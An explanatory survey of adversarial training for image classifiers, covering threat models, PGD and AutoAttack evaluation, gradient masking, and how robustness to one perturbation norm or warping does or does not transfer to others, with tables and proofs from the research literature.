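# Does adversarial training protect against attacks it was not trained on?

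## Threat models and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on examples that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. This gives real but partial protection against the kind of alteration used in training. How far the protection extends to other kinds has been an open question from the start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained only against small changes to pixel values and left broader notions of similarity between images to future research.

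Most classifiers in this research are neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes in pixel values, computes a score for each label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, a quantity that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change people hardly notice can make a network misclassify an image. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014)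 gave a fast way to compute them and used them as training data, which lowered a network's error on handwritten digits.

Those digits came from MNIST, a collection of small grey images that ordinary networks classify with about 99% accuracy. CIFAR-10 is harder. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-100 keeps every tenth ImageNet class, so training on it takes less computation.

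### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and the perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of an input that the attacker may produce. In most of this research, the attacker wants the classifier to output any wrong label and has white-box access, meaning full access to the network, including its weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

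By convention, the alteration must leave the true label intact, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. For example, an altered image of a cat must still show a cat. Ideally the perturbation set would contain every change that people cannot see, but nobody can specify that set. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) point out in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that computers cannot easily calculate how different two images look to people. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, most often a limit on the numerical size of the change. An attack is unforeseen when its perturbation set played no part in designing or training the defence.

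### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ a change to the input, S the set of allowed changes, L the loss and E the average over the data. In the inner problem, the attacker finds the allowed change with the highest loss for each example. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that minimize the average of those worst losses.

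If the worst loss on an example is small enough, no change in the allowed set S fools the network on that example. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S because the formula does not include them, so any robustness to them is a by-product.

For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10 they allowed every pixel value to move by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and handled each training image like this:

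1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has drifted more than 8 from the original, so that it sits exactly 8 away. This is the projection.
5. After seven rounds of steps 2 to 4, adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

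In symbols, one attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. Seven attack steps before each weight update make the update roughly eight times as expensive as an ordinary one.

The loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range, so PGD might stop on a low one and miss a much higher one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients, and they called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. "Universal" here refers to different ways of searching the same perturbation set, and their evidence for it doesn't apply to attacks that use a different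 set.

Protection depends heavily on how well the attack used in training searches the allowed range of changes. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step to the edge of that range. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on its output with a large allowed range, the networks overfitted to that narrow kind of example and had no robustness to PGD, even though PGD was limited to the same range.

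Training with PGD did better. The CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

### Three ways to measure a change

The usual perturbation sets limit the size of the change, which is commonly measured in one of three ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 size is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. An Lp ball of radius ε contains every change whose size in the chosen measure is at most ε. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, use the customary radii of 8/255 (about 0.031) for L∞, 0.5 for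 L2 and 12 for L1.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in all. Four simple changes show how differently the three measures treat it:

| Change to the image | L∞ size (limit 0.031) | L2 size (limit 0.5) | L1 size (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on all 3,072 values | 0.031, inside | 1.74, outside | 96.4, outside |
| 0.5 on one value | 0.5, outside | 0.5, inside | 0.5, inside |
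| 0.009 on all 3,072 values | 0.009, inside | 0.50, inside | 27.6, outside |
| 1 on twelve values | 1, outside | 3.46, outside | 12, inside |

Changing every value in an image by the full amount the L∞ limit allows is faint, but the total change is three and a half times too large for the L2 ball and eight times too large for the L1 ball. Changing a single value by 0.5 fits within both of those balls but is 16 times too large for the L∞ ball. None of the three balls contains another. Croce and Hein explain that researchers choose the radii this way because, if one ball contained the others, the problem would reduce to robustness in one norm.

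The balls do overlap, though. Every change with an L2 size below about 0.22 lies in the L1 ball or the L∞ ball, so a classifier with perfect robustness in those two would also be robust to every L2 change below that size. The usual L2 radius is more than twice as large.

### Counting the survivors

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a given attack. Once there are several attacks, there are two ways to combine the results. Average accuracy is the mean of the separate robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that survive every attack on the list. Here is an invented case with five inputs and three attacks:

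| Input | Unaltered | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Warping attack | Survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Average accuracy is 53%. Union accuracy is 20%, which is lower than accuracy against any single attack, because the attacks succeed on different inputs. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) consider the average useful for seeing how robustness to one kind of change trades off against robustness to another. For security they prefer the union, since a real attacker can use whichever method works on each input.

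A model can look much more robust when its accuracy is averaged across threat models than when it is measured on their union. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes. Its clean accuracy was 83.7%, and its robust accuracy was 48.1% for L∞, 59.8% for L2 and 7.7% for L1. The average of the three robust accuracies is 38.5%, while the union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under all three threat models, is 7.7%.

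### Why defenders seldom know the attack

Defenders often can't know an attack in advance and train on it, as online advertising shows. Ad blockers long relied on filter lists, shared rules specifying which web addresses and page elements to block. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how publishers responded by planting bait elements styled like ads to detect blockers, volunteers who maintained the lists wrote counter-rules, and researchers proposed blockers that would recognize ads by their appearance.

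In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven of these visual detectors and fooled all of them. One detector compared the coarse pattern of light and dark in an image with that of a stored logo that many advertisers put on their ads. Small Lp changes to the pixels had no effect on it, but the researchers got past it by adding at most three transparent rows and columns to the logo, which did not change how the ad looked. Testing the detector only with small Lp changes would have made it seem robust.

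Timing also favours the attacker. An ad blocker runs on the user's own computer, so an advertiser can download it, experiment offline, and publish an altered ad once it works. The blocker then has to classify the ad almost instantly. Its developers can retrain it on the altered ads they find, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that retraining takes far more resources than generating a new attack and is unlikely to help against ads altered in new ways.

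Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, use the contest between advertisers and ad blockers to illustrate why developers will not have seen the worst inputs their systems will face. They describe advertisers as already altering pixels to defeat trained blockers, but the evidence they cite does not show this. Tramèr and colleagues documented tricks with page code in actual use, such as Facebook's repeated rewriting of the code behind its "Sponsored" label. The pixel attacks were their own demonstrations. The example is good evidence that defenders are at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence of how often anyone mounts pixel attacks.

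In the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues, the attacker has full access to the model, and the defender may not train on any attack used in the test.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, and a badly run attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues stress that any particular attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since the attack may miss damaging changes that exist.

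Gradient masking is a common reason for PGD to miss a damaging change to an image. PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD fails even when a damaging change lies close by. Some defences mask gradients by design, for instance by passing the image through a step that has no usable gradient or by adding randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They replaced the steps without gradients with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. PGD adversarial training remained effective, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with it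 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Overconfidence alone can also mask gradients. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the standard loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a model with this problem and divided all its scores by a constant, which made PGD start working without changing any of the model's decisions. Another model's accuracy was 89.48% under PGD with the standard loss and 0.00% under PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores.

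Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which has become the usual test for L∞ and L2 robustness. It combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an input if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. Combining attacks matters because one can fail on a model where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and all four together reduced it to 18.50%. When they ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

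Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. They cautioned that the list might not catch every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that there was no masking, which Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticized in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

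AutoAttack also has limits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* against scoring models at one fixed radius, because a model that leads at that radius may trail at a larger one. When they varied the radius for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

Gradient masking can make a network look robust to attacks it was not trained on. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only against L∞ changes, also kept good accuracy against L2 changes when tested with PGD. Tramèr and Boneh later found that MNIST networks trained against L∞ changes mask their gradients for attacks in other norms, which casts doubt on that result. They then trained a network on gradient-based L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% when they switched to attacks that use no gradients.

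## How robustness to one attack carries over to others

Protection against one attack sometimes carries over to another attack and sometimes vanishes almost completely. Laidlaw and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, against one attack at a time and tested each copy against the others. Two of their attacks set no Lp limit on the change. StAdv shifts pixels by a small, smooth warp, and ReColorAdv changes an image's colours. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2:

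| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Training against L∞ or L2 changes gives some protection against the other norm and a lot against recolouring, but very little against warping. Training against warping protects against almost nothing else. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The L∞-trained network resists recolouring well, but the network trained on recolouring has only 8.5% accuracy against L∞ changes.

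On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues added an attack that alters the frequency values stored in a JPEG file. They set the size of each attack so that people noticed the changes about equally often.

| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 |
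| StAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 |

L2 training carries over to L∞ attacks far better than L∞ training carries over to L2 attacks (46.1% against 3.7%). The L2-trained network has a union accuracy of 12.3%, and no other network in the table exceeds 1%.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the altered images and found that similarly visible changes differ greatly in Lp size. A warp that people barely notice can change pixel values by a large amount. An L∞ or L2 ball containing all five kinds of change would need a very large radius, and training on it would produce a poor classifier.

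### Testing at many sizes

How well protection transfers also depends on the size of the attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. They used 32 attacks of five types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic), with six or seven sizes of each type, each double the one before. Elastic attacks warp the image much as StAdv does.

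For each attack type, they trained several networks, each with a different maximum attack size, and drew the size of each training attack at random up to that maximum. They tested every network against all the attacks and arranged the accuracies in a grid, with one row per network and one column per attack. Each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random. This is harder than producing just any wrong label, so the accuracies are not comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

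Kang and colleagues chose each range of attack sizes so that training against the smallest size would barely reduce clean accuracy, while the largest would either sharply reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it or distort images enough to confuse people. To show why the choice of range matters, they also cut the ranges unevenly, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges.

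Across attack sizes, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the other types. Kang and colleagues call this "some evidence" that L2 is the better choice. Elastic training transferred poorly across sizes. Training against large warps raised accuracy against large warps but lowered it against every other type of attack, a loss that testing at only one size would not have shown.

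Two CIFAR-10 results on warping give another reason for caution about single tests. The L∞-trained network in the first table has 4.8% accuracy against StAdv. Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* reports 59.4% accuracy for a different L∞-trained network against an elastic attack, compared with 0.2% after ordinary training. The results do not contradict each other, because the networks, attack methods and attack sizes all differ, but either one alone would give the wrong impression of how well L∞ training protects against warping.

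### What one ball covers of another

Part of the advantage of L2 training follows from geometry. A classifier that resists every change in a set also resists every change in any subset. If each of an image's d pixel values changes by at most r/√d, the L2 size of the whole change is at most r. An L2 ball of radius r therefore contains the L∞ ball of radius r/√d.

On CIFAR-10, where each image has d = 3,072 pixel values, the L2 ball of radius 1 contains every L∞ change up to about 4.6/255, more than half the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains every L2 change only up to a size of 0.031, which is 3% of the L2 limit of 1, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into a single pixel value.

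The same calculation applies to the comparison by Kang and colleagues, which used images with 150,528 values and L2 settings up to 4,800 on the 0-to-255 scale. An L2 ball of that size contains every L∞ change up to about 12, and the largest L∞ setting was 16. L2 training at that size therefore covers three quarters of the L∞ range, as well as many changes concentrated in fewer values.

L1 and L∞ are further apart. Croce and Hein trained three CIFAR-10 networks, one for each norm, and tested them at the customary radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12:

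| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |

All three networks do well against L2 attacks of this size. The L∞-trained network has almost no resistance to L1 attacks, and better L∞ training helps little. Among five L∞-trained networks that Croce and Hein took from earlier work, accuracy against L∞ attacks ranged from 50.9% to 65.6%, while accuracy against L1 attacks stayed between 5.0% and 10.8%.

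*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped the change to each input value to test how much L1 attacks rely on large changes to a few values. Against an L1-trained network, a strong attack called APGD-L1 kept 96.55% of its successes with a cap of 32/255. Against L∞-trained vision transformers, it kept 95% only with no cap. This is consistent with L∞ training blocking small, spread-out changes but not large, concentrated ones. That explanation does not fit every attack, because a different L1 attack, SLIDE, kept 95% of its successes against the same kind of network with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on ImageNet.

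### When two kinds of robustness guarantee a third

Robustness to both L1 and L∞ changes can guarantee robustness to L2 changes that exceed both the L1 and L∞ size limits. The extent of this guarantee depends on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its output switches from one label to another.

For an arbitrary classifier, the guarantee stops at the edge of the union of the two balls. The smallest L2 change that gets outside both moves one value by slightly more than the L∞ limit and spreads the rest evenly over the other values. Its size is

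$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two radii. For CIFAR-10 this gives the limit of 0.22 mentioned earlier.

An affine classifier does much better. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so its decision boundary is flat. The margin m is the amount by which the sum must move before the label changes.

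1. An L1 attacker does best by putting the whole change into the value with the largest weight, which moves the sum by ε₁ · max|wᵢ|. Robustness to L1 changes means that this is at most m.
2. An L∞ attacker does best by moving every value by the full limit, which moves the sum by ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ|. Robustness to L∞ changes means that this is also at most m.
3. The sum of the squared weights cannot exceed the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs. Combining this with the two limits gives

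$$\sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i|w_i|\cdot\sum_i|w_i| \;\le\; \frac{m^2}{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}$$

4. An L2 attacker with radius r can move the sum by at most r times the square root of Σwᵢ², and so by at most r · m/√(ε₁ε∞). This does not exceed m as long as r is at most √(ε₁ε∞).

For an L1 radius of 12 and an L∞ radius of 8/255, √(ε₁ε∞) is 0.61. An affine classifier that is robust within both radii is therefore robust to L2 changes of up to about 0.61, nearly three times as large as the union of the L1 and L∞ balls alone guarantees. The customary L2 radius is within this limit.

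In geometric terms, the guarantee extends from the union to its convex hull, which consists of the two balls and every point on a straight line between any two of their points. A flat boundary that misses both balls cannot cut through the space between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, proved the exact radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the hull:

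$$r=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. When that ratio is a whole number, the formula reduces to √(ε₁ε∞). For the CIFAR-10 radii, the formula gives 0.614, although their later paper reports 0.6178. This radius does not depend on the number of pixel values, whereas the radius from the union shrinks as images get larger.

Many deep networks are affine in pieces, though not as a whole. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, divides the space of possible images into flat-sided regions and acts as an affine classifier within each. The regions are convex, so a region that contains both balls around an image also contains their convex hull, and the guarantee holds there. If the balls extend past the region's edge, the theorem covers only smaller balls that fit inside.

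Guarantees for one norm carry over poorly to others. Croce and Hein tested six CIFAR-10 networks trained for provable L2 or L∞ robustness, using small radii (2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L∞). For the best of the six, they could prove robustness to all three kinds of change on only 2.0% of test images. The attacks they tried left between 27% and 49% of images correctly classified, so much of the shortfall may come from the limits of the proof methods. When they trained a network to keep region edges and decision boundaries far from the inputs in both L1 and L∞ distance, the provable share rose to 35.4%, but clean accuracy was only 53%.

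For ordinary deep networks, the hull radius is a rule of thumb, which Croce and Hein tested in their later paper. They took an L∞-trained network and briefly trained it further on L1 and L∞ attacks, using several pairs of radii with the same product. The hull formula predicts almost the same L2 robustness for every pair, about 0.62, while the union formula predicts values from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured L2 robustness was similar for all the pairs, as the hull formula predicts. These results come from attacks on one type of network, so some perturbation inside the hull could still fool it.

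### Larger changes in the same norm

An attacker may also use the expected norm but exceed the expected limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate network for each of five L∞ limits and tested every network at all five. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. The last row shows their method, a single network that receives the limit as an extra input.

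| Trained at | Tested at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| All five, told the test limit | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |

The network trained at the matching limit is almost always the best of the five separate networks. Hou and Liu conclude that robustness at one limit generalizes poorly to others, but the results support a milder conclusion. A network trained at 4/255 has 36.6% accuracy against attacks at 8/255, only 6.5 points below the network trained at 8/255. The losses between L∞ and L1 are far larger. Training at a higher limit also protects against attacks at every lower limit, since the higher limit allows all the same changes to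 an image, but it reduces accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered images.

The combined network uses one set of main weights for all limits. A small added module takes the limit as input and rescales and shifts the network's intermediate values accordingly, which adds 4.6% to the number of weights. During training, the limit varies at random among the five values. The network also did well at limits not used in training. With the input set to 8/255, it had 64.0% accuracy at 5/255 and 51.4% at 7/255, compared with 60.1% and 48.7% for the network trained only at 8/255. These limits lie inside the training range, so the results do not show how it would perform against attacks beyond 8/255.

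Hou and Liu acknowledge that their method needs the attacker's limit as an input, and they leave the case of an unknown limit to future work. This matters because real attackers do not disclose their limit. Fixing the input at 8/255 is a workable substitute on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy over the five limits was 73.1%, compared with 69.8% for the network trained only at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, however, the larger of their two combined networks reached only 21.8% at 8/255, while a network trained at that limit reached 39.6%.

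Robustness also falls gradually on full ImageNet as changes exceed the limit used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested a network trained against changes of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% at that limit, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised accuracy at 8/255 only to 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7%.

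### The effect of architecture and pre-training

Two networks can be almost equally robust to the attack they were trained on but differ greatly in their robustness to other attacks. Singh and colleagues compared ImageNet networks from earlier work that had been trained against L∞ attacks. A ResNet-50 had 35.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 18.2% against L2 and 3.9% against L1. A small vision transformer had 36.6% against L∞, 41.4% against L2 and 21.8% against L1.

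They then trained their own networks against L∞ changes of 4/255 and varied the design. One change was to the first layers, known as the stem. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and processes each one on its own, while a convolutional stem passes small overlapping filters across the image in several stages. They also tried pre-training, which here means starting adversarial training from a network that already classifies unaltered ImageNet images well. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The L2 and L1 radii in these tests were 2 and 75:

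| Network | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, patch stem | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| ConvNeXt, patch stem, pre-trained | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
| Vision transformer, patch stem | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| Vision transformer, convolutional stem | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
| Vision transformer, patch stem, pre-trained | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |

In ConvNeXt, the convolutional stem hardly changed L∞ accuracy but added 11 points of accuracy against L2 attacks and 10 against L1 attacks. Singh and colleagues do not know why it helps so much. The benefit was smaller in their larger networks, and in a large vision transformer the convolutional stem lowered L1 accuracy from 33.1% to 31.2%.

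Changes that improve robustness to the training attack can also reduce transfer to other attacks. Pre-training raised the L∞ accuracy of the vision transformer with a patch stem by 7 points but slightly lowered its accuracy under the other two norms. Heavy data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped, mixed and distorted images, raised the L∞ accuracy of the pre-trained ConvNeXt with a patch stem from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered its L2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1%. With a convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved accuracy under all three norms. Someone choosing between networks by L∞ accuracy alone could therefore pick the one that transfers worse.

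Robust accuracy on ImageNet has since risen considerably. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack with larger networks and more synthetic training images. But the gap between attack types persists in newer kinds of model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested L∞-trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that they resisted L∞ changes but remained vulnerable to L2 changes and to conspicuous patches on the image.

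## Why robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to L∞ attacks and robustness to L1 attacks can conflict, so an L∞-trained network's weakness against L1 attacks may not be just a gap in its training. They described a task in which one classifier resists small L∞ changes, another resists small L1 changes, and no classifier does better than guessing against both.

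### A task in which two attacks conflict

The task, which Tramèr and Boneh took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

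The strong feature, x₀, equals the label with probability p₀. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for one label and −η for the other. The constant α sets how informative the weak features are together. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but adding up many of them averages out the noise.

If d = 10,000, α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95, then η is 0.03. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100. Its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the sign of x₀.

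Now suppose an L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06, and an L1 attacker can make changes that add up to at most 2:

| Classifier | Unaltered accuracy | Under L∞ change of 0.06 | Under L1 change of 2 | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 99.9% | 99.9% wrong, 0.1% right | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

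The L∞ attacker can't change the sign of x₀, but shifting all the weak features by 0.06 moves their sum by 600, from about 300 to about −300. The L1 attacker can turn x₀ from 1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. Which feature is robust therefore depends on how the attacker's changes are measured:

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn x₀ from 1 to −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shift all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 | 0.06 | 6 | 600 |

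The contrast grows with the number of weak features, because the L∞ size of the shift falls in proportion to 1/√d while its L1 size rises in proportion to √d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the L∞ half of this calculation as the cleanest explanation of adversarial examples. In that explanation, a model that relies on many weak features is vulnerable to an attacker who can shift them all at once.

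Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive if, on a two-label task like this one, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 against them. A classifier that always gives the same answer does equally well. Their Theorem 1 establishes that L∞ changes of size 2η and L1 changes of size 2 are mutually exclusive for this task. The proof works by making inputs with opposite labels look the same:

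1. Take an input with label +1. The L∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature, which moves their means from η to −η. The weak features now look like those of a −1 input, while x₀ still looks like that of a +1 input.
2. Take an input with label −1. The L1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀. Now x₀ looks like that of a +1 input, while the weak features still look like those of a −1 input.
3. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution. If a classifier answers +1 on a share q of them, it is right on a share q of the inputs from step 1 and a share 1 − q of those from step 2.
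4. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1. Attackers who adapt their changes to the classifier can only lower that total.

The argument holds for classifiers of any size or shape, and more training data would not help. A classifier that used x₀ against one attack and the weak features against the other would fail because it could not determine from the input which attack was used.

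### Hiding the strong feature

Theorem 2 replaces the L1 attacker with one who rotates or shifts the image slightly. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let x₀ vary around the label with standard deviation 1/α. All the weak features have the same distribution, so rearranging them doesn't help the attacker, who can gain only by moving x₀ to one of N positions. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

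A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring all N positions and summing the remaining weak features, but an L∞ attacker can reverse that sum. A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the L∞ attacker but must locate x₀. By Theorem 2, any classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

The proof again relies on making inputs with opposite labels look alike, though only approximately. The attacker moves x₀ to a random one of N positions, where one unusual value among many noisy ones barely changes their joint distribution. This holds whether x₀ has the correct sign or the wrong one, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Tramèr and Boneh use this to construct moves that make x₀ appear to have the wrong sign, and the argument from Theorem 1 then applies.

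For α = 2, at least 200 weak features and 49 positions, they found one classifier with an error below 10% against the L∞ attack and another with an error below 10% against the moves. They estimated numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. However, the model omits much of what matters in photographs. Its weak features are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related, and a shift preserves most of those relations.

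### Opposite demands on a linear classifier

Linear classifiers face a similar conflict on many kinds of data. As the previous section showed, the sum of a linear classifier's weights, ignoring signs, limits its robustness to L∞ attacks, and its largest weight limits its robustness to L1 attacks. These measures are dual norms. A few large weights help a classifier resist L∞ attacks, while many small, equal weights help it resist L1 attacks. The two classifiers in the example are the extremes, since one has a single weight on x₀ and the other has 10,000 equal weights on the weak features.

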